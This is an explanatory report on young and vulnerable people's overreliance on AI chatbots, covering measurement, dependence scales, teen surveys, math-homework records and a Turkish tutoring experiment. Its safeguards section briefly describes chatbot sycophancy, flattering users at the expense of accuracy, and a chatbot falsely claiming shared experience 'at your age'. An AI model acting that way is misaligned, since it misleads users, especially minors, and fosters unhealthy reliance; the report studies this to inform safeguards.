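# Overreliance on AI assistants and safeguards for young and vulnerable users

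## What overreliance means and who is most exposed to it

Overreliance on an AI assistant means relying on it more than its accuracy, or the user's own goals and wellbeing, can justify. These assistants are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn to produce fluent replies from huge amounts of text. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle many tasks, from algebra to travel plans, while companion chatbots such as Replika are designed to sustain a social relationship with the user. These categories overlap in practice, since a teenager can ask the same chatbot for help with an essay plan and a quarrel with a friend.

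Concern about relying too much on machines is older than chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite a 1997 typology of automation that distinguished "misuse", relying on a machine too much, from "disuse", ignoring a machine that works. Chatbots have widened the problem because they answer questions on almost anything in a human manner, and because so many young people use them (roughly two-thirds of American teenagers, by one survey). Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that emotional reliance also has commercial value. A company that rewards engagement (how often and how long people use its product) therefore has a reason to make a chatbot feel like a friend.

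### Wrong answers, lost practice and emotional reliance

The most obvious form of overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person in a hurry may distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. A person can use an assistant heavily without overrelying on it, for example by consulting it fifty times a day but checking the answers that matter.

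Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. It does harm when the user meant to learn the task or will one day have to do it alone. This is true even when the assistant is accurate, because a student who copies twenty correct solutions still misses the practice. People offload arithmetic to calculators without much regret because, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. People use language models for writing, reasoning and judgement together, and the models still make mistakes in all three. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "offloading" only for the deliberate, calculator-like case and "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's judgement as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

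Emotional reliance is turning to an AI for comfort or company in a way that is hard to stop or that displaces other people. A shy teenager who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has that conversation is using it well. Another who spends just as many hours with the chatbot but stops having such conversations with people may be emotionally reliant on it.

Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of overreliance. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) suggest that much so-called AI dependence may be "adaptive delegation", in which people productively hand over routine work. They consider use a problem when it brings real impairment in daily life, loss of control or distress. That test works better for emotional reliance than for lost practice, which a student may not notice until the exam.

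### How researchers measure it

Experimenters usually plant wrong answers to measure whether people accept them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. Its replies contained plausible falsehoods, and the researchers checked how many remained in the finished work. The people who overrelied most tended to skip reading the task at the start and to paste in whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the falsehood.

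High overall accuracy can hide overreliance. In a hypothetical case, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts all 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and correctly works out the other four alone. The user finishes with 84 right answers, four more than the assistant. But the overreliance rate counts only the questions the assistant got wrong, and the user accepted 16 of those 20 answers, a rate of 80%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 80, only four points less than this user.

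The overall risk is the product of the two rates. If the assistant errs on 20% of questions and the user accepts 80% of those errors, 16% of all questions end in an accepted mistake. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) makes a similar calculation, combining how often a model is confidently wrong with how often people rely on confident wording. The risk was nearly 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. If the invented assistant improved to answer 95% of questions correctly and its user's habits stayed the same, the risk would drop to 4% while the overreliance rate remained 80%. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the mistakes of better systems are harder to spot, in which case the overreliance rate could even rise.

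Real rates can be as high as the invented one. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles. Most could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time.

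A user who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer unaided, so agreement alone does not prove reliance. Some researchers therefore record people's first answers, show them the AI's advice and count how often they switch. For numerical estimates, they use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the gap between it and their first estimate. Someone who guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75.

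People also rely too little on AI assistants. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of 315 quiz conversations, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 conversations, more often than they followed an incorrect one. The researchers concluded that these students did not overrely. But the counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because students can follow bad advice only when the chatbot gives it, and a mostly accurate chatbot rarely does.

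Lost practice calls for another measure, unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task once the AI is gone, because scores earned with the AI's help cannot show this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they cannot easily paste. On supervised college placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. For a student with a 75% chance of success, that would mean a drop to about 69%. The researchers did not observe these students using AI, and the estimate is imprecise, ranging from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. But on unsupervised tests, the same calculation gave an 85% rise, which is difficult to explain without chatbots.

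Researchers mostly measure emotional reliance with self-report scales, in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots." These scales are cheap and can capture feelings that click logs can't, but it is unclear whether they measure the right thing.

### The dispute over "dependence"

Many of these scales come from research on addiction. Dagnino and colleagues found questionnaires adapted from scales for smartphones, social media and computers, and one study that took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Some items measure only a preference, such as always choosing AI to find information. The choice of scale matters because a cut-off score determines who is classed as dependent. In one survey of Chinese adolescents, 17% met the cut-off for dependence on AI, and 24% did a semester later.

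Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, reject the addiction label. They argue that it requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which research on chatbots has not provided. They fear the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool. The psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, is more inclined to keep the question open. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, lists a chatbot disorder, but Vasiliu wants clinicians to stay alert to patients who lose control of their chatbot use.

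Dependence scales fit young adults badly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) conducted an online survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. Yet this group also scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale, and its typical answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the strongest disagreement available. In their own words, they described asking AI first whatever the question, handing over schoolwork and decisions, and feeling their skills fade. Only five used chatbots for companionship.

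The scales may miss a real problem, or "dependent" in everyday speech may mean something milder than a disorder. The answers fit both readings, and each is probably true of someone in the sample. They suggest that these young people mostly meant offloading, and a scale built around craving and withdrawal is the wrong way to measure that. The findings cannot be generalized to younger teenagers or devoted users of companion chatbots, who might answer quite differently.

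### Why adolescents may be more exposed

People usually need to know something about a subject to catch a wrong answer, and teenagers have had less time to learn. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students mostly noticed false output in coding and technical topics, the areas they knew, so it is unclear how much they missed elsewhere. Many of the Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) blamed wrong answers on how they had asked and tried rephrasing the question. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), elementary and middle school pupils designed chatbots with a more confident manner than high-schoolers did, perhaps because certainty sounded trustworthy to them. It is reasonable to infer that teenagers accept more errors than adults do, but none of these studies tested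 this by giving both groups the same planted errors.

The argument that adolescents are more exposed because their self-control is still developing rests almost wholly on developmental research. According to Neugnot-Cerioli's summary, the brain systems that respond to reward mature earlier than those that support impulse control and long-term planning. Adolescents reason well in calm conditions but less well when social feedback or an immediate reward is involved. A chatbot provides both at any hour. But the underlying studies concern risk-taking and peers, so applying their findings to chatbots is an extrapolation.

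Much the same goes for relationships. Teenagers learn to get along with others partly through friction, as when a friend unexpectedly takes offence and the teenager changes their behaviour in response. Neugnot-Cerioli worries that an always agreeable AI partner removes these corrections. The closest evidence from research on AI is that teenagers with more stress and weaker relationships are especially drawn to chatbots with a relational style, meaning that their replies suggest friendship, feelings or commitment. This evidence shows who finds such chatbots appealing but does not measure how the chatbots affect teenagers' social skills.

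Some findings suggest that being younger does not always mean greater risk. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* found high trust but no sign of emotional overreliance in daily use. In the records that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed, the drop in time spent on word problems was steepest in high school and absent in fifth grade, so exposure seems to depend on access and independence as much as on immaturity. Neugnot-Cerioli warns that findings about adults do not automatically apply to adolescents, and thinks that adolescents' sensitivity to feedback could let them gain more than adults from well-designed support.

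### Lonely, ill and struggling users

For other vulnerable groups, the evidence does come from people who use AI, but most of it is correlational. Dagnino and colleagues found that loneliness and social anxiety recurred among people with compulsive or emotional patterns of use, and that four studies consistently linked depression with compulsive use. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a similar result from Danish high schools, where students who used chatbots for friend-like conversation reported more loneliness and less social support than non-users. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may deepen loneliness, or both. Researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire that people fill in only once. Over half the studies in the review also sampled university students.

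Taking a chatbot away from someone with a mental illness can also hurt them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes distress after the sudden loss of an AI support as a possibly normal response, but notes a more extreme risk in rare cases of delusional attachment.

Students under academic stress appear to rely on AI more, partly because they expect it to improve their results. Shaw and Nave found more surrender to AI among people who scored lower on fluid intelligence, enjoyed effortful thinking less or trusted AI more. A few studies in the review by Dagnino and colleagues also link overreliance with higher academic self-confidence, although poor measurement may explain some of that link. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more or were more familiar with them were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

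### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is a product feature, model behaviour or access rule that aims to prevent harm to the user. Some safeguards address wrong answers and lost practice by changing the answer, so that the assistant offers a hint instead of a solution or states how uncertain its answer is. Liu and colleagues list the known drawbacks: explanations can backfire, models estimate their own certainty poorly, and making users think first can lead them to ignore good advice.

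Other safeguards change how the model talks to users. They reduce its claims to have feelings, or its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a workshop in which groups wrote two replies to a teenager with a jealous best friend. The practical advice barely differed, but in one reply the chatbot claimed to have gone through the same thing "at your age", which a filter that checks only for harmful content would not catch.

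Limits on time or access include break reminders, nightly cut-offs and minimum ages. Milton and colleagues found that self-described dependent users came back several times a day, more often than other users, but that the length of their individual sessions did not differ reliably. A timer that resets with each session would therefore miss them. For users with a strong attachment, an abrupt cut-off carries the withdrawal risks already described.

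Finally, a company can alert other people, such as a parent when a conversation suggests self-harm. Alerts depend on detecting the risk, and *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a test in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and AI. The paper also describes a long-standing objection that parental controls undermine young people's autonomy and trust by restricting and monitoring them. Its review of 100 studies found that most countermeasures were only proposals. Researchers had built few of them and tested fewer, and the tests often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm.

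Any of these measures can be a default, which applies unless someone changes it, or a lock, which the user cannot change. For example, a chatbot might stop replying at ten in the evening on teenagers' accounts. This rule is a default if the teenager can switch it off, but if only a parent can, it is a lock for the teenager and a default for the parent. A lock for minors works only if the company knows which accounts belong to them. The company can ask for proof of age or use age prediction, which estimates from an account's activity whether its user is a minor. If age prediction mistakes a teenager for an adult, the lock does not apply to that teenager's account.

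## How much young people rely on AI: surveys and homework records

Most American children have used AI, and a minority say they would struggle without it. The size of that minority depends heavily on which products a survey covers and how its questions are worded. Surveys also miss habits that young people hide or don't notice, so some of the most useful evidence on overreliance comes from a math website's records, which show how long students spent on each problem and whether they could solve similar ones under supervision.

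### Signs of dependence among children aged 9 to 17

The survey with the youngest respondents is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It sampled 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, who answered online in March 2026, although its publisher, an American nonprofit that campaigns for safer children's media and tests AI products, calls it a census. Of these children, 86% used some form of AI and 24% used it daily. Daily use rose from 17% among 9- to 12-year-olds to 30% among 16- and 17-year-olds. The survey counted automatic summaries in search results as AI, and more children had used these (75%) than chatbots (67%), so some of the daily users may be children who look a lot of things up.

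When the pollsters asked how hard a month without AI would be, 20% of the children who used AI answered "somewhat" or "very" hard. Among daily users, 42% gave one of those answers, though only 11% chose "very hard". Of the children who used AI for homework, 16% agreed that they had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, as did 28% of those who used AI for homework every day. Among all users, 11% agreed that AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do, compared with 22% of children who found it hard to make friends.

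Common Sense Media counted each of these three answers as a sign of dependency. It found at least one sign in 29% of users and 52% of daily users, but all three in only 4% of users. The three questions measure different things. A teenager might dread a month without AI as a driver would dread a month without a map, and still be relying on it sensibly. The homework question comes closer to measuring overreliance, because a child who can't begin an assignment alone may have lost practice. But a child who found homework hard before chatbots existed would give the same answer. Children who had difficulty staying focused on assignments did use AI more, with 56% using it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the others.

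The margin of sampling error for the whole sample is 3.8 percentage points either way. There were only about 290 daily users, so by the same formula the true figure behind that 42% could be anywhere from roughly 34% to 50%. Pollsters reached the children through parents on a standing survey panel, and after refusals at every stage, only about 4% of the people originally approached were represented in the results. Weighting corrects for differences in age, income-related traits and region, but not for unmeasured differences, such as how relaxed a family is about screens.

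Lonelier children used AI more. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. Happiness differed less. Daily users rated their lives 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs 8.5. Only 5% of children would go to a chatbot before a person to talk about feelings or personal problems, although this rose to 14% among those who often felt lonely.

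The survey also tested what children know about AI. Only 35% recognised that AI cannot tell true things from false ones, while 42% believed it could and 23% did not know. Children who said they knew "a lot" about AI did little better, at 37%. The question is blunt, since today's chatbots judge many statements correctly and a child who answered "probably true" may have been generalising from experience. Still, children who believe that AI has already separated true from false have little reason to check its answers.

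### How teenagers use AI for schoolwork

Homework gives most teenagers their opportunity to overrely on AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Much of this use was light. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 23% did "a little" of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, and 10% did all or most of it. In a class of 25, that 10% would be two or three pupils.

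How pupils use AI's help matters more than how often they ask for it. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,017 teenagers in April and May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026). Seven in ten used AI tools for schoolwork. Of these users, 63% got answers from AI and did at least one of three things with them: 35% corrected or improved the answers using what they knew, 31% reworded them to sound like themselves, and 25% handed them in unchanged. This last group is about one in six of all the teenagers surveyed.

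In the same survey, 77% of users also got help that stopped short of an answer, such as ideas or comments on their writing. Since 63% and 77% add up to 140%, at least 40% of users must do both. The same pupil may copy a chemistry answer and ask for feedback on an essay, so it makes little sense to divide teenagers into cheats and honest learners. Two-thirds said that AI helped them understand their work, not just finish it faster, yet 39% felt they were missing out on learning and 38% said they came up with fewer ideas of their own.

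Only 10% of all the teenagers said they turned to an AI tool first when they got stuck. Another 12% searched the web with an AI summary available, which often also means getting the answer from AI. Far more asked a teacher or parent (26%) or tried to work the problem out alone (25%). These answers suggest that most teenagers still have other habits to fall back on, although some may have given the answer they thought they should.

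Teenagers' use of chatbots differs considerably between countries. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in Brazil, France and the United States in late 2025. It included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many teenagers use one at all. Daily use was reported by 46% of the Brazilians, 36% of the Americans and 20% of the French. In Brazil, 70% called chatbots moderately or very important in their daily lives, compared with 38% in the United States and 30% in France. Similar shares in Brazil (34%) and the United States (31%) frequently used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings, compared with 14% in France.

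Teenagers in these countries are presumably at much the same stage of development, so immature self-control cannot explain gaps of this size. Adult use differs in the same direction. According to figures that Bickham and colleagues cite, close to 60% of adults in Brazil actively use AI, compared with just over 20% in France. The exact levels for teenagers warrant some caution because the researchers recruited through an online survey platform. Pew found that about three in ten American teenagers used chatbots daily and 64% used them at all, which implies that nearly half of teenage users did so daily, well above the 36% in this survey.

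### Advice about mental health

The best figures on emotional use come from RAND, an American research institute, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026) reports that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental-health advice. Of these users, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody about it.

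Such use was more common among 18- to 21-year-olds and among female respondents, whose odds of having sought advice were about twice those of males. People who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.9 times the odds of those who had not, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. Many young people therefore use chatbots in addition to professional care, or perhaps as a stopgap between appointments. The survey does not show how many others used them instead of seeking care.

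A year earlier, a similar survey by the same institute had found a lower figure, 13.1%, and The Washington Times (2026) reported the difference as a rise of more than 40%. But regular use barely changed. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of those who sought advice did so monthly, or about 8.6% of all respondents (HealthDay, 2025). In the later one, 42.8% did so at least monthly, or 8.2% of all respondents. The growth came from people who had asked only once or occasionally, and someone who asks a chatbot about exam nerves twice a year is probably not emotionally reliant on it.

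### Why the surveys disagree

The American surveys found very different results on questions that seem to be the same. To make the figures easier to compare, the table shows them all as shares of all respondents. The two census percentages are calculated from the census's figures for AI users.

| Survey | Ages and date | Used AI for schoolwork | Used AI for feelings or mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
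| Common Sense Media, census | 9–17, March 2026 | 73% (any AI) | 32% (discussing feelings or personal problems) |
| Common Sense Media, schoolwork survey | 13–17, April–May 2026 | 70% (AI tools) | – |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17, September–October 2025 | 54% (chatbots) | 12% (emotional support or advice) |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, November 2025 | – | 19% (mental-health advice) |

In the schoolwork column, Pew asked only about chatbots, while the other two surveys also included writing assistants and similar tools, so the difference between 54% and about 70% half a year later should not be read as growth. In the last column, "personal problems" includes things few teenagers would call a mental-health matter, such as a quarrel over a borrowed jacket.

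Question wording can change results even between surveys from the same publisher. In the census, 73% of children said that their school or a teacher had told them during that school year what they should and should not use AI for. In the NORC survey, begun a month later, only 44% of teenagers said that a teacher had ever discussed this in class. An email to all pupils would count in the census but not in the NORC survey. Figures for dependence are likely to be at least as sensitive to wording, because dependence is much vaguer than school rules.

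### What young people hide or cannot see

Some of the behaviour that matters most is embarrassing or against the rules, so some young people may not admit to it in surveys, particularly since surveys of under-18s usually reached them through a parent. Nearly two-thirds of the young people who took mental-health questions to a chatbot told no one. About half of parents in the Pew survey said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. In the NORC survey, 44% of those who used AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school device or network, and 59% of these had switched to their own device.

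In the Pew survey, 59% of teenagers said that pupils at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, but only 10% said they did all or most of their own schoolwork with a chatbot. Both figures can be accurate, because a few persistent cheats are enough to make cheating a regular event. Teenagers may also be repeating rumours about other pupils and underreporting their own use.

Rismanchian and colleagues describe a small study of 70 undergraduates that found direct evidence of students concealing AI use. From the students' behaviour and written work, researchers found that between 41% and 70% had left most of an assignment to a chatbot at least once. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it. If teenagers behave at all similarly, the surveys understate how much homework teenagers leave to AI. Surveys of cheating at American high schools found almost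 no change after ChatGPT's release. Pupils may have swapped one method of cheating for another, or many may not regard their chatbot use as cheating.

Even honest respondents can't report every kind of overreliance, because people who accept a wrong answer usually believe it is right. The 91.7% who found mental-health advice helpful were describing how it felt to them, and they might rate a flattering reply as highly as a sound one.

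### Whether distress comes before dependence or after it

*Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* reports a correlation of 0.34 between anxiety and dependence on AI among medical students. One-off surveys like this one cannot show whether distress leads to AI use or follows from it, and a third factor such as bullying could cause both.

Measuring anxiety and dependence on AI in the same students at least twice helps show whether one predicts later changes in the other. Researchers can compare students who start out equally dependent and see whether the more anxious ones become more dependent later. They can also compare equally anxious students and see whether the more dependent ones become more anxious. Statisticians call this a cross-lagged design.

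Huang and colleagues studied Chinese adolescents over a semester. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, reporting that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Motives connected distress to dependence, since distressed adolescents more often used AI to escape their troubles or find company, and those who did became more dependent. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* notes that this differs from research on internet addiction, where addiction and poor mental health tend to worsen each other.

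On this evidence, much of the loneliness that surveys find among frequent users probably predates their chatbot use. But Nagata and colleagues call the longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited", and the finding that dependence did no harm is the less certain part of the result. A semester may be too short for harm to appear. The study measured anxiety and depression, so it could have missed a slow loss of friends or of confidence in doing one's own work. Even if distress comes before dependence, dependence could still do harm, because a distressed teenager who comes to rely on a chatbot may put off getting help that would have worked.

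Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, measured AI dependence among 865 Chinese undergraduates in November and their distress the following May. The more dependent students were more distressed, which seems to contradict the result for adolescents. But the researchers did not measure distress in November, so the students who were distressed in May may have been just as distressed at the start. They say their design cannot show whether dependence or distress came first.

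*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, presents a more serious challenge. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing at the end, apparently because they spent less time with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, so the result relies on a statistical correction for those who left. Devoted users of a companion service also differ from pupils who mainly ask ChatGPT about homework, and dependence could well harm one group but not the other. The studies agree more on the importance of motive. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), a one-year follow-up of 114 adults, also found that emotional use explained more of the path to later problems than frequency of use did.

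### Ten years of mathematics homework

Unlike surveys, records of behaviour don't depend on what people are willing to say. McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform, ALEKS, adapts its lessons to each student. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records of students learning on it between 2015 and 2025, from fifth grade (age 10 or 11) to college algebra. ALEKS added no AI tutor or AI hints after ChatGPT's release, so any effect of chatbots on these students had to come from outside the platform.

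The study compares word problems with graph problems, in which students move points or lines on the screen, to help rule out other explanations. A new timetable, a weaker year group or a redesigned website should affect both types about equally. If students are using chatbots to do their homework, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to graph problems, but only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

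The researchers estimated this relative change with a regression. In words, it reads:

average log time on a topic in a quarter = the topic's usual level + the general level of that quarter + β × (1 for a word problem, 0 for a graph problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT's release) + error

In symbols, for topic j and quarter q:

Y(j,q) = δ(j) + τ(q) + β · W(j) · T(q) + u(j,q)

The term δ(j) allows some topics to take longer than others, and τ(q) accounts for anything that speeds up or slows down all topics in a given quarter. T(q) is zero before ChatGPT's release and then rises by one each quarter. β then measures the extra change per quarter in time spent on word problems. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, the exponential function converts β into a percentage change.

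For high-school topics β was -0.0341, so relative study time fell by exp(-0.0341) - 1, or about 3.4%, each quarter. Over the eleven quarters the total is

exp(11 × -0.0341) - 1 = exp(-0.375) - 1 ≈ -0.31

or a fall of 31%. (Simply multiplying 3.4% by eleven would give 37%, which is too much, because each quarter's fall applies to an already smaller amount.) A word problem that would otherwise have taken ten minutes now took just under seven. The fall was 27% in college topics and 9% in middle school, and in fifth grade the researchers could detect no change. Time on graph problems stayed stable at all ages.

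These figures assume a steady decline. The high-school estimate fell to 14% when the researchers assumed a single drop at ChatGPT's release, and rose to 42% when they let the rate of decline change over time. A steady decline fits the gradual spread of a new tool better than a single drop does, but the 31% estimate is imprecise because it depends on the assumed shape of the decline.

The trends before ChatGPT were not quite parallel either, and the method uses the earlier gap between the two types of problem to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. High-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems. Adjusting for this drift, which ran opposite to the later fall, makes the high-school fall larger, at 37%. But nobody knows whether the drift would have continued. The researchers treat the study times as supporting evidence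 and base their main causal claims on supervised tests.

### Supervised tests as a check

Students might have become faster at word problems for reasons other than AI use, such as better teaching. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues examined a placement test on the same platform, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some students take the test under supervision in a testing centre, and others take it at home. The researchers had 12.2 million response times, about 4.5 million of them from supervised tests.

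In unsupervised tests, the time students spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. In supervised tests, the relative time barely changed, and the data ruled out a shift of more than about 3% in either direction. Better teaching, improved reading or a new tendency to rush would have made students faster in both settings. The contrast is therefore strong evidence that students were getting outside help when unsupervised, and the timing points to chatbots.

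Saving time does not in itself harm learning, since a student who asks a chatbot to explain a method might finish sooner and understand it better. To see what students retained, the researchers looked at supervised answers to extra questions that the platform, ALEKS, assigns at random. ALEKS normally chooses questions according to how well a student is doing, which would distort the comparison. The researchers applied the same type of equation to the odds of a correct answer and estimated β at -0.0260 per quarter. Over eleven quarters, that multiplies the odds by exp(-0.286), or 0.75, which is the 25% fall.

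A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is a smaller fall in the probability. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a student with a 50% chance of answering correctly has odds of 1 to 1. A 25% fall reduces those odds to 0.75 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. The loss in percentage points depends on how difficult the question is for the student, and one who starts at 90% drops only to 87%. In a typical class, the effect would mean a few more wrong answers per hundred word problems.

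### How far the causal reading holds

The evidence for lost learning is much more limited than the evidence for saved time. The study times come from millions of records, but the supervised retention result rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of between four and five answers per question each quarter. The p-value is 0.037, meaning that if ChatGPT had made no difference, an estimate at least this far from zero would still occur by chance in about 4 of every 100 such studies. For a student who starts at 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of half a percentage point to a loss of 14 points.

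Other reasonable calculations give p-values on both sides of the customary 0.05 threshold. The researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave an effect as large as the real one. This happened in 5.6% of shuffles, or 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty. Modeling the change as a single drop instead of a steady decline gives an 18% fall in the odds and a p-value of about 0.06. The effect doesn't disappear in any of these calculations, but the 25% is a rough estimate from a small sample, and a second sample of the same size could easily give 10% or 35%.

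The 85% rise in the odds on unsupervised tests (p = 0.021) provides a further check. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains why scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. A curriculum change, for instance, should move both in the same direction.

Students were very probably using chatbots on the unsupervised tests, but the argument is less conclusive about learning, because the rise in unsupervised scores and the fall in supervised scores could have separate causes. If students' reading had declined after the pandemic, word problems would have become harder for them while graph problems stayed much the same, and supervised scores would have fallen just as they did. Chatbots would still have raised the scores of students who took the test at home. The researchers found no sign of diverging trends before ChatGPT's release, but they had so few answers per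 quarter that a modest divergence would have been hard to see.

The study also does not directly link each student's homework to that student's test, because the learning records and the placement tests come from different groups of people. The students who pasted their homework into a chatbot may not have been the ones who later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company has a commercial interest in how schools respond to chatbots, although the results are unflattering to it because they suggest that ALEKS may credit students with skills they do not have.

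Some errors probably make the estimates too small. A language model sorted the problems into the two types and agreed with a human expert on 86% of a test batch. Random sorting mistakes like these make the two types look more alike, which pulls the estimate toward zero. Newer chatbots can read a screenshot of a graph, and AI agents can operate a web page, so graph problems are becoming a less reliable baseline for work done without AI. If students begin to use AI for both types, the gap between them will close even as students do less of the work themselves.

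The drop in study times and the difference between supervised and unsupervised work make it very likely that many high-school and college students let chatbots do part of their homework. It is plausible, but less certain, that they learned less as a result. More records of the same kind would not fully settle this, because students chose for themselves whether to use AI. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in Turkish high schools, where researchers randomly chose which classes could practise mathematics with a chatbot and then took it away for the exam.

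## A tutor that gives hints and a chatbot that gives answers: the Turkish mathematics experiment

In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school practised mathematics with their notes and textbook, with a plain chatbot, or with a chatbot instructed to give hints and withhold solutions. Unlike in the homework records, pupils were randomly assigned to the kind of help they got. They then took an exam without any help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that pupils with the plain chatbot beat the textbook group in practice but did worse in the exam. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025, and papers on later trials of AI tutors routinely cite it.

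### Three groups and two sets of instructions

The school already placed pupils in classes at random, except in honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. The researchers assigned about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 to the three groups. Each class stayed in its group for four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

In every session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. Pupils then practised on problems that teachers had written, and only this stage differed between the groups. Finally, they took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one from the practice. Both the practice and the exam counted toward pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try hard in both. Independent graders marked the papers.

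Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked identical on screen. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the hidden instructions for each. The plain version, GPT Base, had a few lines telling it to tutor the student through the problem and to "follow the student's instructions carefully", so it usually gave the answer to students who asked for it.

GPT Tutor had much longer instructions. It had to ask for the pupil's work so far before helping, start with as little information as possible and add more only if the pupil was still stuck. One line read, "You should in no circumstances provide the student with the full solution." If a pupil proposed an answer, GPT Tutor had to confirm or reject it.

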